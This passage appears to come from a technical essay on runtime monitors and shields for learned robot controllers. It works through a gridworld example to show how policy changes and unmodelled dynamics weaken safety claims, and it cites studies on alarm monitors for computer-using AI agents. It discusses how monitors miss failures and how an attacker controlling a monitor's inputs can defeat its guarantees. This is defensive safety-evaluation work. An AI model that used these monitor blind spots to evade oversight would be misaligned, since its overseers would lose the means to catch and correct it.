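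Neither test is clearly a covariate shift or a dynamics change. An obstacle changes which cells are unsafe, so it changes the safety property. If it also physically blocks the robot, the transition law changes too, but the safety model already includes that change. The equivalent on the robot's line would be to move the drop from cell 6 to cell 5 and update the shield with the new position. Passing such a test gives no evidence about how the shield handles a wind missing from its model.

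To test that kind of robustness, an experimenter could leave an obstacle out of the safe set until the robot's sensors detect it, or add an outcome that the safety model doesn't list, such as a slide of two cells. The number of collisions would then be a real finding. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. An obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of their grid, so a shield that had to avoid all of them would leave the robot little room.

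### "The false-alarm bound is 5%, so the risk of an accident is at most 5%"

The bound limits the probability of an alarm when the model is right. The accident risk is the probability of a fall, whether the model is right or wrong. Consider a robot that starts in cell 4 and tries to step left 140 times, about as long as the monitor needs to detect the wind. In calm air, where the model is right, it falls with probability 0.26. In the wind, it falls with probability 0.98. If the wind blows on one working day in ten and a day has 140 steps, the risk per day is about

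0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.33

and the 5% doesn't appear in the calculation.

A strict limit on false alarms can make accidents more likely, because the monitor may become slower or miss more failures. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for AI agents that operate computers, set the limit at 5% and repeated a held-out test 200 times. On average, false alarms occurred in 1.9% of successful runs, but the monitor caught only 24% of failures, compared with 56% when the limit was 20%.

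Some methods do limit missed detections. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the probability that the monitor misses a fault by

δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV

where δ is the accepted miss rate, |A| is the number of calibration records and TV is the total variation distance between the faulty cases used for calibration and those in deployment. With δ = 0.05 and 99 records, the bound is 0.06 if the two distributions are the same, but a distance of 0.20 raises it to 0.26. Either a new policy or a new wind can increase this distance, and the calibration records alone can't show by how much.

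An accident bound also has to account for what happens between the fault and the response. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes Kaczmarek's bound on the risk of failure over a fixed period, which uses the monitor's measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays. Calculating it requires measurements of how the monitor performs when something is wrong. The paper adds that such a bound assumes random errors, so it does not cover an attacker who controls the monitor's inputs.

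The backup policy can also fail. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) separates η, the risk that the original safety argument fails, from the risk that the runtime check approves an unsafe action at a given step. If η is 1% and the check's risk is 0.01% per step, the total risk over 100 steps is at most 2%. A single dynamics change can invalidate both numbers.

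### Testing the policy and the transition law separately

An evaluation can distinguish these claims by varying the policy and the transition law independently. Suppose the robot works in cell 3 under its old policy and in cell 4 under its improved policy, and in both cases then keeps stepping left. The table gives the true risk of falling within three steps. The right-hand column gives that risk when there is wind along the whole line.

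| | Transition law fixed | Transition law changed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy frozen | 0.016 | 0.091 |
| Policy improving | 0.063 | 0.203 |

With a frozen policy and a fixed transition law, the evaluator can measure the ordinary accident rate and check that false alarms stay within their limit. This test is the baseline for the other three, and a good result shows only that the system works under the conditions its data came from.

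If the policy improves while the transition law stays fixed, the evaluator can test whether the familiarity detector flags the new cells and whether the shield rejects actions that the data don't support. Any transition alarms beyond the permitted false alarms come from a model that was already wrong. The coverage theorems for learned-model shields apply to this case because they assume a single transition law.

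Testing a frozen policy under changed dynamics shows how many accidents happen before the alarm and whether the backup policy still works. But the visited states don't stay constant, because the wind also changes where the robot spends its time. The evaluator therefore has to compare outcomes for the same state and action, and should run the test without telling the shield about the change. The Dyna-Q experiments kept the learned action values from training but gave the shield a correct safety model, so they don't test what happens when the change is unreported.

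The last combination, with both the new policy and the wind, is closest to real use, and the other three can't replace it. In the table, the new policy alone adds 0.047 to the risk and the wind alone adds 0.076. Adding both to the baseline gives a predicted risk of 0.138, which is under a 15% limit, but the true risk is 0.203 because the wind does more harm near the drop. However, an evaluator who ran only the combined test couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the policy and how much from the wind.

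### A claim that somebody can check

"The shield keeps the robot safe" is too vague to test. A more useful claim names the policies, the covered region, the period and the transition laws to which it applies. It also states what the system monitors and how soon somebody must respond. For a robot whose recordings cover only cells 1 to 3, the parts might be:

| Part | The robot's claim | What ends or breaks it |
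|---|---|---|
| Policies | any policy that always steps left in cell 3 | a new policy that steps right there |
| Covered region | cells 1 to 3, with at least 300 records of each permitted move | the robot enters cell 4 |
| Period | until Friday evening | the deadline passes without new trials |
| Admitted dynamics | each move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time and covers at most one cell | a transition alarm or a two-cell jump |
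| Monitoring | a camera records the cell and the outcome after every step | a gap in the recording |
| Response | an engineer lifts the robot out of cell 4 after at most one more step, and cuts the power before the next step after an alarm | a late response |

The covered region has to include every place the robot could reach during the period the safety claim covers. From cell 3, the robot could fall by slipping three times in a row. The recordings show that the probability of the first slip is at most 0.35, but they contain no data on cells 4 and 5, so the lowest upper limit they can support for the three-step risk is also 0.35.

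The engineer's deadline prevents the accident despite the missing data. From cell 4, the robot needs two more steps to fall, so lifting it out after one step prevents a fall in any wind that moves it at most one cell at a time. The interval then limits only how often the engineer has to act, at most 35% of the time after steps left from cell 3. Cutting the power after a transition alarm is less protective because the wind may have been blowing for 140 attempts by then.

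*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots with learned control, has similar requirements. For each monitored condition, it requires the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority who confirms or resolves the event. The robot's claim lacks this last item, so it should also name the person who decides when to switch the power back on. The framework ties each claim to a particular system version, task and environment, and requires an impact analysis after fine-tuning or online adaptation, so a new policy would trigger a review. But its list of signals has only one entry for "distribution shift", which a designer could satisfy with a familiarity detector that misses story B.

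*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) comes closer to asking for the admitted dynamics. For shields and runtime monitors, it asks under which dynamics, sensing, timing and control authority the monitor is valid, and says the evidence should include deliberately injected violations and measured response times. It grades the evidence for each necessary part of a claim as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the whole claim can be graded no higher than its weakest part. Under this rule, good route-finding in the Dyna-Q tests could not make up for the lack of tests with unreported changes.

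A safety claim can also lapse before the robot becomes dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a shift may invalidate the data behind a monitor's threshold without immediately making operation unsafe. For example, a weak wind on the robot's line can move a success rate just outside its interval while the risk stays under the limit. The paper proposes assurance cases that link each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that new observations during use can strengthen or overturn the claim.

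*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and for corrective action before drift causes harm. It also calls for the validated properties to keep holding as the environment changes, but it describes comparing only the validated agent with the current agent. A robot that still runs its approved policy would pass that comparison even if wind changed the effects of its actions, so the monitoring also has to compare the outcomes of those actions with the outcomes in the original data.
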